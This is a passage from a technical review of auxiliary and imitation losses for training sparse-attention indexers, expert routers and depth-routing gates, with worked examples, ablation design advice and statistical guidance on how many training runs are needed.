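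Lai and colleagues attribute the decline to the main model simplifying its attention, which made it easier to imitate. If every head spread its attention evenly, an indexer could copy it perfectly by giving every token the same score. The KL loss would be zero, but the model could no longer focus on anything. In their formula, however, the teacher attention has its own stop-gradient. The leaked gradient therefore pushed the hidden vectors to suit the indexer, and could have simplified the attention only indirectly, because the attention heads use the same vectors. The ablation is stronger evidence for blocking the leaked gradient than for this explanation.

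The warm-up also helped, improving results on both short texts and long-text retrieval. When a model trains from scratch, its attention sharpens rapidly over the first few hundred steps. An untrained indexer selects almost at random during this period, which gives the main model uninformative tokens to learn from and the indexer a poor teacher. But *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports training sparse attention from scratch on sequences of 64K tokens with no dense warm-up. Every layer of that model also reads a window of recent tokens regardless of what the indexer selects, which may limit the damage from bad early selections.

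Early versions of MiniMax's design forced the selection to include the first block and a wider window of nearby tokens. Dropping this rule left MMLU at 60.5 and changed RULER by only 0.1 points at 8K tokens. At 32K tokens the two versions differed by 4.3 points, so calling their overall retrieval "comparable" slightly overstates the similarity. Without the rule, the indexer still learned to choose nearby tokens and the first block. Many heads put a large share of their attention on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink, so an indexer that imitates them selects that token's block as one of its 16.

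### Attention weight is not importance

A token with a large attention weight may not be worth selecting. *Stem* (2026) points out that a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the output, however much attention it gets. *Sparse Attention Is Matrix Approximation, Not Choosing from a Bag of Values* (2026) makes the criticism more general, arguing that methods should look for the selection that best preserves the attention output, while most look for the largest attention weights.

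Suppose one head may keep two of four earlier tokens. Their attention weights are 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.05 for D. The table gives the head's output for every pair under two sets of values, after rescaling the pair's weights to add up to 1.

| Tokens kept | Attention kept | Output if the values are 0, −1, 1, 1 | Output if the values are 0, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
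| A and B | 0.70 | −0.43 | 0.43 |
| A and C | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| A and D | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| B and C | 0.55 | −0.09 | 1.00 |
| B and D | 0.35 | −0.71 | 1.00 |
| C and D | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A selector that imitates its teacher perfectly keeps A and B in both cases, because the teacher consists only of the attention weights. With the first set of values, one of the two tokens it keeps contributes nothing, and the error is 0.43. Keeping B and C would reduce the error to 0.09. With the second set, A and B are the best pair. A selector that depends only on attention weights therefore cannot choose the best pair in both cases.

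The error is the product of two factors:

$$o - o_S = (1 - \tau)\,(o_M - o_S),$$

where $\tau$ is the share of attention kept, $o_S$ is the average value of the selected tokens, and $o_M$ is the average value of the missed ones, both weighted by attention. *ClusterAttention* (2026) notes that work on sparse attention commonly focuses on the missed attention, which is only the first factor. Keeping the tokens with the highest weights minimises that factor and ignores the other.

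A selector that accounts for the values can still distort the output. *Stem* derives a rule that keeps the tokens with the largest product of attention weight and value size. This rule chooses B and C in both cases, which changes the output in the second case from 0.60 to 1.00. The output rises because A, which has a value of zero, was holding the average down. *SpargeAttention2* (2026) splits the error into the contribution of the dropped tokens and the effect of rescaling the rest. Here the dropped tokens contributed only 0.05, but rescaling added 0.45. An attention sink may therefore be worth keeping even if its value vector is tiny.

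### Tokens the indexer has missed

The sparse stage has a different problem, because the KL loss covers only the tokens the indexer has already selected. Suppose the indexer gives the four tokens the probabilities below.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Indexer's probability | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Gradient on the score in the warm-up | 0.08 | −0.24 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
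| Gradient on the score in the sparse stage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The indexer selects A and C and misses B, which has the second-highest attention weight. In the warm-up, B gets the largest gradient of the four, and gradient descent raises its score. In the sparse stage, the loss compares only A and C. Their attention weights and their indexer probabilities are both in the ratio 8 to 5, so the loss is zero and can't correct the omission of B.

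Training on other tokens and queries may still raise B's score, because the indexer uses the same weights to score every token for every query. Isolated errors should therefore be less of a problem than consistently missing a type of token. The language-modelling loss trains the main model to predict text without B. DeepSeek's warm-up used only 0.2% of the training tokens, but it was the only stage in which the imitation loss could directly correct a missed token. MiniMax's imitation loss also can't do this after its warm-up.

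### How good a perfect imitator would be

*How Much Dense Attention is Necessary* (Wang, Razanajato et al., 2026) measures how much accuracy a model loses when its selector imitates attention perfectly. Its "oracle" computes the full attention in each layer, averages it over the heads, keeps the tokens with the highest weights, and recomputes the attention over those tokens. This saves no time, but it separates the accuracy lost by following the teacher from the accuracy lost because an indexer copies the teacher badly.

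The oracle stayed within 0.48 points of dense attention on a set of retrieval tests, run on the language model Qwen3.5-9B with texts of 4K to 100K tokens and budgets of 256 to 2,048 tokens. The teacher's flaws therefore did little harm in these tests. But retrieval tests suit selection by attention weight, because the answer sits in a few tokens that the model must attend to strongly. Wang and colleagues also stress that the oracle's selection may not be the best one for the task.

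An imperfect teacher does less harm when the selector has a large budget. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 128 attention heads and selects 2,048 tokens for each query. A token that gets a sixteenth of one head's attention, and none from the others, makes up 1/2,048 of the summed target, and at most 2,048 tokens can have a share that large. A selector that imitated the target perfectly would therefore select every token that gets more than a sixteenth of any one head's attention. It would also select some unimportant tokens, but would lose little by doing so.

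Some evaluations can't detect the teacher's flaws because they measure only how well the indexer imitates the teacher. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) reports the share of dense attention that its selection keeps, and Lai and colleagues report how many of the most-attended blocks their indexer finds. In the four-token example with the first set of values, A and B keep the most attention of any pair but have almost five times the error of B and C.

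Even the dense output may be the wrong target. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) analyses a case in which one token carries the answer and the rest add noise. When attention to that token is strong enough, keeping only the top tokens gives a more accurate answer than exact attention, because it removes some of the noise that a selector would keep if it reproduced the dense output perfectly.

### Ranking losses and end-to-end training

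Top-k selection only requires the indexer to order tokens correctly around the cut-off, but the KL loss trains it to match the attention probabilities of all tokens. Suppose the tokens just above and just below the cut-off have attention weights of 0.00011 and 0.00009. If the indexer swaps these two probabilities, it keeps the wrong token, but its loss rises by only 0.000004.

In *Multi-layer Indexer*, Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026) add a ranking loss to correct this. For each token in the teacher's ranking, the loss falls as the indexer scores that token higher relative to the ones ranked after it. They use it to retrain the indexers, about 0.5% of the model's weights, for a faster design in which layers attend to tokens chosen by earlier layers. With both losses weighted equally, retraining recovered little accuracy when many layers kept an indexer, but reversed a collapse in accuracy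 when very few did. However, a ranking loss can't correct the teacher itself, and two tokens with almost equal attention weights contribute differently to the attention output only if their value vectors differ.

Training the indexer on the main loss would remove the need for a teacher, but the indexer's scores would then have to affect the output. To make them do so, Lai and colleagues gave the indexer its own value vectors and added its attention output to the layer's output. They compared three versions of the pilot model, all sparse from the first step.

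- **Language-modelling loss only:** the model kept its ability on short texts but was poor at retrieval from long ones.
- **KL loss only, without the added output:** retrieval improved, but performance on short texts fell.
- **Both:** this gave the best balance.

In the first version, the main loss unintentionally rewarded the indexer for producing a useful extra output, which isn't the same as choosing useful blocks for the other heads. The second version removed that output and, with it, some of the model's attention capacity, so its weakness on short texts doesn't show that imitation is harmful. When Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison on a converted model with a warm-up, the extra output made no consistent difference. MMLU was 66.4 with it and 67.3 without it, and RULER at 32K tokens was 79.7 with it and 80.4 without it. The final design therefore uses the KL loss alone.

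*Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) trains indexers for four frozen Llama 3 models with a loss that compares the sparse and dense models' attention scores, as is usual, and also their final predictions, which are closer to the real goal.

The main loss can also guide a hard choice without a gradient if there are few enough options to test. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets most layers of a 47-layer model reuse another layer's selection. It removes indexers one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal gives the lowest language-modelling loss on a fixed set of texts. A full search takes 1,081 forward passes. With a quarter of the indexers left, the model performed about as well as the original and better than one that kept every fourth indexer.

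When Bai and colleagues retrained indexers to serve several layers, they returned to imitation and summed the KL losses for all those layers. They prove that this gives the same gradient as imitating the layers' average attention. A token that matters to only one of four layers therefore counts for a quarter of what it would in that layer's own target. *ADIndex* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead combines its targets with a maximum, so a token counts fully if it matters to any query in a group. However, its teacher is DeepSeek's trained indexer, so the new indexer may also learn to miss the tokens that the original misses.

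### Training conditions that differ from deployment

A selector trained to imitate a reliable teacher can still fail under conditions that were absent from its training. In *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers*, Dai, Quan and Taha (2026) trained an indexer for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on sequences of 8K tokens. It worked well at that length, but at 16K tokens it found only 13% of the tokens with the highest attention, and perplexity was more than 1,000% higher than with dense attention.

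The cause was how the indexer represents position. It rotates its query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions, so each distance between two tokens corresponds to a particular set of rotations. Beyond 8K tokens, this produced rotations that had never occurred in training. Compressing the position numbers into the range used in training largely restored the indexer's selections, which shows that it could still match content.

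Dai and colleagues' remedy is to keep the training sequences short but make the position numbers jump by a random amount at a random point. A token 5,000 places back might then count as 25,000 places back. The frozen teacher uses the same numbers, so its attention shows how the selection should change with distance. On two of three models, an indexer trained this way on 8K-token sequences came within about 0.5 percentage points of one trained on 32K-token sequences, measured by the increase in perplexity at lengths up to 32K. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training took 66% less compute per token. The method assumes that the teacher works properly at the larger distances.

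DeepSeek's warm-up has its own mismatch, because the teacher's attention comes from a model in which every layer reads all the tokens, whereas in the deployed model each layer's input has already passed through sparse layers. The later sparse stage removes this mismatch, but its teacher covers only the selected tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, some indexers search only a pool of candidates that an earlier indexer has chosen. The model avoids a similar mismatch by applying this restriction in the last phase of training as well as in use.

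### A teacher that assumed too much computation

In *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, Lin (2026) found that a model did better without its teacher. In the last four of the model's 12 layers, a gate sends half the tokens through the full feed-forward network and the other half through a much smaller one. Lin trained only the gates and the small networks, about 0.8 million of the model's 157.5 million weights. A straight-through estimator carried the main loss's gradient to the gates, so unlike an attention indexer, they could learn without a teacher.

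The teacher estimated how much each token would benefit from the full network. For a given layer, it ran the token through both networks and compared the prediction losses over the next few tokens:

$$u^\star = \text{loss}_{\text{cheap}} - \text{loss}_{\text{full}}.$$

In both runs, every later layer used its full network for all tokens. This made the label easy to compute and independent of the other gates, but in the real model half the tokens take the path that uses less compute at each of those layers. One auxiliary loss trained the gate's score to equal $u^\star$, and another trained the score to rank pairs of tokens in the same order as $u^\star$.

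Lin tested a plain gate and a more elaborate one that predicts each path's result before choosing. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Gate | Teacher's losses | Best validation loss | Steps to reach a loss of 5.065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | 5.0636 | 14,167 |
| Plain | No | 5.0589 | 8,333 |
| Predictive | Yes | 5.0614 | 12,667 |
| Predictive | No | 5.0597 | 9,833 |

Removing the teacher improved the loss for both gates with every seed. Training the predictive gate also took 39% less time, 1.75 hours instead of 2.87, because there were no labels to compute. The faster learning was a larger effect than the improvement in final loss, which lowered perplexity by only about 0.5% for the plain gate and 0.2% for the predictive one.

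The ablation also changed which gate did better. The predictive gate learned faster and reached a lower loss with the teacher, but the plain gate was very slightly ahead without the teacher. Lin suggests that the predictive gate's extra auxiliary loss had helped partly by offsetting the teacher's bias, though no experiment has tested this.

Lin's leading explanation is that the label does not match the real model. Full networks in later layers can correct some of the error from a low-compute step, so the label understates the harm that step does. The gate uses only the order of the scores, so this bias matters only when it changes that order. For example, the label might give token X a benefit of 0.05 and token Y a benefit of 0.03, while under real routing the benefits are 0.06 and 0.12. The teacher would then favour X, although Y benefits more.

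Another explanation is that the teacher made the gates learn exact values, although top-k uses only their order. Without the teacher, the plain gate's average probability settled at 0.62 with one seed and 0.37 with the other two, but it still sent exactly half the tokens through the full network each time. The teacher's losses may also have been too strong, as the main one had the same weight as the language-modelling loss. Or their gradients may have conflicted with those of the language-modelling loss on individual tokens.

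Lin lists three experiments that could help distinguish between these explanations: varying the weights of the teacher's losses, computing the label under the gates' actual choices, and removing the two losses one at a time. For instance, if a much smaller weight made the teacher helpful, the assumption about later layers used to compute the label would be a less likely explanation.

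## How ablations identify an unintended objective

Lin's three proposed follow-ups test different explanations for the harm the teacher did. In general, designers need to choose an ablation that tests for the fault they suspect.

### Six ways to change an auxiliary loss

| Change | What it can show | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the loss | Whether training needs it | Removing the reconstruction task from sign-aware autoencoders |
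| Vary its weight | Whether the harm depends on its strength | Weakening the micro-batch balancing loss |
| Change which weights it can move | Whether it does harm through weights it wasn't meant to train | Unfreezing the decoder in gated autoencoders |
| Keep the formula but change the data | Whether the harm comes from the examples it covers | Counting expert loads on shuffled tokens |
| Repair only the suspected side effect | How much of the damage that side effect explains | Rescaling features to undo shrinkage |
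| Measure what changed as it reached its minimum | Whether training met the goal or found a shortcut | Uniform gate probabilities with uneven loads |

A sweep over the auxiliary loss's weight can have two bad outcomes. *ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines weak negative transfer as the auxiliary loss harming the main task at the weight in use. Strong negative transfer means it harms the main task at every positive weight, so tuning the weight can't fix it.

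A sweep can miss the fault if the auxiliary loss is the blocked part's only source of gradient. In the gate example from the first section, the threshold ends at 0.75 for every positive loss weight, so the sweep gives a flat line, which looks like evidence that the loss is harmless. With Adam, a common optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, the loss weight hardly affects even the speed of training.

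Varying how many sequences are balanced together can reveal effects that a sweep of the loss weight doesn't. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained small mixture-of-experts models in 98 configurations that differed in balancing method, strength and the number of sequences balanced together. With one sequence at a time, a weaker balancing loss made the experts more specialised but less evenly used. Balancing over more sequences improved the trade-off between specialisation and even use.

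An auxiliary loss often trains parameters that its designers did not intend it to train. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that a balancing loss in layer 10 also sends gradients to the feed-forward network in layer 1, and questions whether that network should be responsible for the balance. A stop-gradient on each router's input would test this by letting the loss train only the routers.

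The improvement from a fix made after training is only a lower bound on the damage an auxiliary loss caused. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note, for instance, that rescaling an autoencoder's features can't correct poor directions learned under the L1 penalty.

The formula for a loss doesn't show how the model minimised it. A squared balancing loss is lowest when mean probabilities are uniform across the batch. A router can achieve this by spreading every token evenly or by routing confidently to specialised experts, as in the earlier example of code and novels. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) concludes from this minimum that the loss hinders specialisation, but only measurements of the individual routing choices can show which kind of routing the model learned.

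The measured value of an auxiliary loss can also fall for reasons other than training on it. In *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026), changing only the router's optimiser substantially lowered the measured balancing loss in runs that didn't train on that loss.

Changing a loss partway through training helps separate its immediate effects from its lasting ones. Qiu and colleagues tried widening the balancing scope during training, and also narrowing it from 512 sequences to 2 at the halfway point. Narrowing it removed 95% of the wider scope's perplexity advantage. Narrow balancing therefore also does harm late in training, although an abrupt change in routing may itself be disruptive.

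### Why removal can mislead

Removing a gate's only source of gradient shows that the gate needs some training signal, but a loss that trains it toward the wrong objective would pass this test as easily as a good one. Replacing a component with a simpler counterpart is more informative, and Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, considers this the most rigorous kind of ablation when a natural counterpart exists. For a gate, the counterpart could be a random choice with the same budget, a fixed rule or a different training target.

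Removing a component also leaves the other settings at values that designers tuned with it present. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) measured each of several changes twice, by adding it to an early version of a training script and by removing it from a later one. A tenfold higher learning rate made training 1.7 times as fast in the early version and 3.2 times as fast in the later one. Adding a faster number format to the early version cut training time by 17%, but removing it from the later version also cut training time, by 6%.

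Switching off part of a trained model measures something different from retraining the model without that part. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) studies models that label each item in a sequence. When their normalisation layers pooled statistics along the whole sequence, the results of the two tests differed by roughly a factor of ten, because switching off a component also cut a path that the rest of the model used.

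*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticises papers that propose many changes without proper ablations, but also calls ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method".

### Losses that cover for each other

Two auxiliary losses may each be able to prevent the same failure. The table gives invented validation losses for such a pair.

| Invented numbers | Loss B on | Loss B off |
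|---|---|---|
| Loss A on | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Loss A off | 2.01 | 2.20 |

Removing either one costs 0.01, so both look nearly useless. Removing both costs 0.20. The interaction, which *CONCORD-Rec* (2026) calculates for pairs of training components, is

$$M_{11} - M_{10} - M_{01} + M_{00} = 2.00 - 2.01 - 2.01 + 2.20 = 0.18,$$

where the subscripts show whether A and B are on. It would be zero if the two effects simply added up. Single removals can also overstate the effects. If the model scored 2.20 in every cell except the one with both losses on, each removal would cost 0.20, and the two costs would add up to twice the total benefit.

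Removing a component can have the opposite effect depending on which other components are present. In vector quantisation, removing the commitment loss was disastrous without code resets, but with resets it improved reconstruction for the larger codebooks.

*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in a model that labels satellite images. Removing its four components one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.0284, while the full model beat the bare network by 0.0925. The paper attributes the difference to the components' overlapping roles. But it used one seed and one data split, and did not train the full model with all four components disabled, so other differences between the full model and the bare network could also contribute.

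Testing every combination of four components takes 16 runs per seed. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used eight, chosen so that interactions between pairs don't distort the estimate for any single component. However, the eight runs can't distinguish an interaction between the first two components from one between the other two.

Shapley values credit each component with the average of what it adds across all the orders in which designers could add the components. In the invented example, loss A saves 0.19 without B and 0.01 with it, so its share is 0.10. *ModelLens* (2026) used this method on a system that recommends AI models and found that a model's name and its description were largely redundant, which removing one component at a time had obscured. The average measures each component's share of the credit for the whole system, but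 designers deciding whether to drop A still need to know that it saves only 0.01 when B is present.

### The angle between two gradients

A direct measurement can show whether an auxiliary loss pulls against the main loss without a separate training run. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, use the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

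$$\cos\phi = \frac{\nabla L_{\text{main}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{aux}}}{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{main}} \rVert\, \lVert \nabla L_{\text{aux}} \rVert}.$$

In their example, the main loss is $(\theta - 10)^2$ and the auxiliary loss is $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, both gradients push $\theta$ up, so the cosine between them is 1. At $\theta = 5$, they push in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. Their method uses the auxiliary gradient only while the cosine isn't negative. They prove that training still reaches a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough, but they don't prove that it gets there faster.

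The cosine rule reduced the harm from the auxiliary loss but didn't always eliminate it. In one test, the main task was to recognise handwritten digits and the auxiliary task was to recognise the same digits rotated by 135 degrees. The error was 2.11% with the main task alone, 2.50% with both losses and 2.37% with the cosine rule. In a simple navigation game with a perfect teacher, the rule did worse than always following the teacher, because noise in the gradients made good advice appear to conflict with the main task.

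Later work casts doubt on the angle between gradients as a measure of harm. Jiang and colleagues found no strong correlation between gradient conflict and worse results on held-out data. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, often conflicts with the main loss but still helps by reducing overfitting. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) also found almost no correlation between the amount of conflict and how well a task generalises. The angle can also be unreliable if the two gradients come from different examples. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) split a set of molecules between tasks and found that the angle became less informative as the tasks shared fewer molecules.

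Even a reliable angle omits how far the weights will move. Navon, Achituve and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation*, start from a model trained to convergence on the main loss and add an auxiliary loss with a tiny weight $\phi$. The main loss on held-out data then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL_{\text{held-out}}}{d\phi} = -\nabla L_{\text{held-out}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_{\text{aux}},$$

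where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Dividing by the curvature gives more influence to flat directions, in which a small push moves the weights a long way.

Neither formula works for a fully blocked selector. The main loss gives it zero gradient, so the angle is undefined, and zero curvature, so $H$ has no inverse. In a gated autoencoder, designers could measure the angle for the shared encoder directions but not for the gate's bias. With a straight-through estimator, they would be comparing the auxiliary gradient with a pseudo-gradient.

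Designers can instead apply a small auxiliary update to the selector, run the hard model on many examples and check whether the main loss falls. In the gate example, the auxiliary loss helps until the threshold reaches 0.5 and does harm after that, so a test early in training would miss the problem.

### Comparing a selector with the best choice

Designers can try every possible selection when there are few combinations. Choosing 2 of 8 experts gives 28 combinations, but choosing 8 of 256 gives about 400 trillion. For sparse autoencoders, finding the exact best set of features is NP-hard, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a greedy search in place of the trained encoders. The greedy search still beat both the ordinary and the gated encoder, though by a smaller margin for the gated one.

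The most useful comparison is between the selector's own selection, the selection that scores best on the auxiliary target, and the selection that gives the lowest main loss. If the selector's selection matches the second but not the third, the auxiliary target is the problem. If it matches neither, the selector may need more training or better inputs.

*BASE* (2026) applies this idea to a method that limits how many experts a model loads for a batch. It computes the method's score from the experts' real outputs, which separates errors in predicting the score from flaws in the score itself. This oracle would be useless in deployment because it has to run every expert first. *MoE-Spec* (2026) found that searching for the experts that best reproduce the full output worked better than using the router's ranking. The router scores each expert separately, so it often picks several that do similar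 work.

The routing used as a reference needs testing too. Falke and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts and assigned each language its own experts. This apparently ideal routing did worse than learned routing when applied to every token, because digits, punctuation and names don't belong to one language. It beat all the learned routers when applied only to the half of the tokens that were easiest to classify by language.

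### Learning the auxiliary loss from held-out data

Some methods automatically adjust the auxiliary loss so that it helps reduce the main loss. Navon and colleagues learn how to combine several auxiliary losses by measuring the main loss on a separate set of examples. ForkMerge trains two copies of the model for a while, one with the auxiliary loss and one without, then searches for the mixture of their weights that does best on validation data. ForkMerge should work even for a blocked gate, because it compares measured results. In the gate example, it would stop the threshold near 0.5.

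Every positive weight on the loss leads to 0.75 there, so designers would have to learn the target, not just the weight. *AlignedHPO* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that set the weights of losses from those that adjust settings inside a loss. But a more adjustable loss brings a risk of overfitting. Navon and colleagues prove that even the loss $(\phi - W)^2$, with a learned target $\phi$ for a single model weight $W$, can fit the held-out examples perfectly if the model is flexible enough. Designers therefore need a third set of examples for the final test.

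Automatic methods should also be compared with simple ones. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat complex methods for combining tasks. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) got competitive results from fixed weights, although they could be less stable. *AANG* (2022) searches for auxiliary losses automatically, which requires extra forward and backward passes for every loss sampled. The paper recommends a fixed combination when time is short.

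### How much evidence is enough

A million validation tokens from one training run still amount to one observation of the training method. Krishnamachari recommends at least ten seeds and, where possible, using the same seeds for both versions so that designers can compare them in pairs. If $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is about

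$$n \approx \frac{8}{(\Delta/s)^2}.$$

To detect a difference of 0.01 in validation loss, designers need eight pairs of runs if $s$ is 0.01 and 32 if it is 0.02. They rarely train large models that many times, so most ablations on these models can establish only large effects.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that an auxiliary loss is harmless. Krishnamachari tests for harmlessness by setting a margin in advance, such as 0.01, and checking that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

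Both versions should also get equal compute and tuning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers and found that most of the claimed speed-ups over the standard optimiser disappeared under fair tuning. Rankings often changed during training, so the version that leads early may not be better at the end.

An ablation needs a measure of success that differs from what the workaround rewards. Total training loss is unsuitable because it includes the auxiliary loss. An indexer's agreement with its teacher is also unsuitable, because an indexer can agree closely with a bad teacher. The safest choice is usually the main loss on new data, computed with hard decisions and without auxiliary terms.

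### A protocol for a new gate

Suppose several layers of a language model each have a gate that sends a quarter of the tokens through a compute-heavy block. The main loss gives the gates no gradient, so an auxiliary loss trains each one to predict how much the block would change a token's vector. The designers suspect that the largest changes aren't the most useful.

1. **Fix the measure.** The designers choose validation loss with hard gates, hold the budget at a quarter of the tokens, and set a margin of 0.01. A few pilot runs tell them how many seeds they need.
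2. **Search small inputs.** They take many 12-token passages and, in one layer, try all 220 ways of choosing three tokens, leaving the other gates alone. This needs no new training.
3. **Train the alternatives.** Each run changes one thing, uses the same seeds as the original and gets its own search over learning rates.
4. **Test combinations.** If two changes help, they train all four combinations of the two.

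Step 2 might give these invented results:

| How the three tokens were chosen | Average main loss |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.20 |
| By the gate | 3.10 |
| By the largest actual changes | 3.09 |
| By trying all combinations | 2.95 |

Perfect predictions of the auxiliary target would improve the loss by only 0.01, while the best choices would improve it by 0.15, which suggests that the target is the problem. However, the search that finds the best choices sees the words the model is trying to predict, so no real gate could match it. To find out how much of the gap a real gate could close, the designers can train a copy of the gate on the best choices from some passages and test it on others. If the copy reaches a loss of 3.00, a better target could recover at least 0.10.

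The training runs then separate the possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Run | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The target favours the wrong tokens | Train the gates to predict how much the block lowers the main loss, with the other gates making their real choices | Main loss falls |
| The gates haven't learned the target | Give the gates more capacity | Predictions of the target and main loss both improve |
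| The auxiliary loss disturbs the rest of the model | Put a stop-gradient on the gates' inputs | Main loss falls, even if the gates predict the target no better |
| The labels come from unrealistic conditions | Keep the target, but compute it with earlier gates making their real choices | Main loss falls and the selected tokens change |
| The auxiliary loss has the wrong strength | Vary its weight | Main loss falls at another weight |
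| The choice of tokens hardly matters | Choose tokens at random | Main loss stays within the margin |

The new target in the first row also uses realistic conditions, so the designers should compare it with the run in the fourth row as well as with the original. The old target was the problem if only the new target helps, while the original conditions were the problem if both runs help equally. The weight sweep is informative only while the auxiliary loss can still change the rest of the model. Once a stop-gradient confines the loss to the gates, the designers should expect a flat line whether or not the target is right.

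If no alternative beats the original by more than the margin, the auxiliary loss may still have the wrong minimum, but the designers have no evidence that this matters at this size. Any change that helps needs to be tested again on a larger model. In the optimiser comparison, even the best alternatives' speed-ups shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights.
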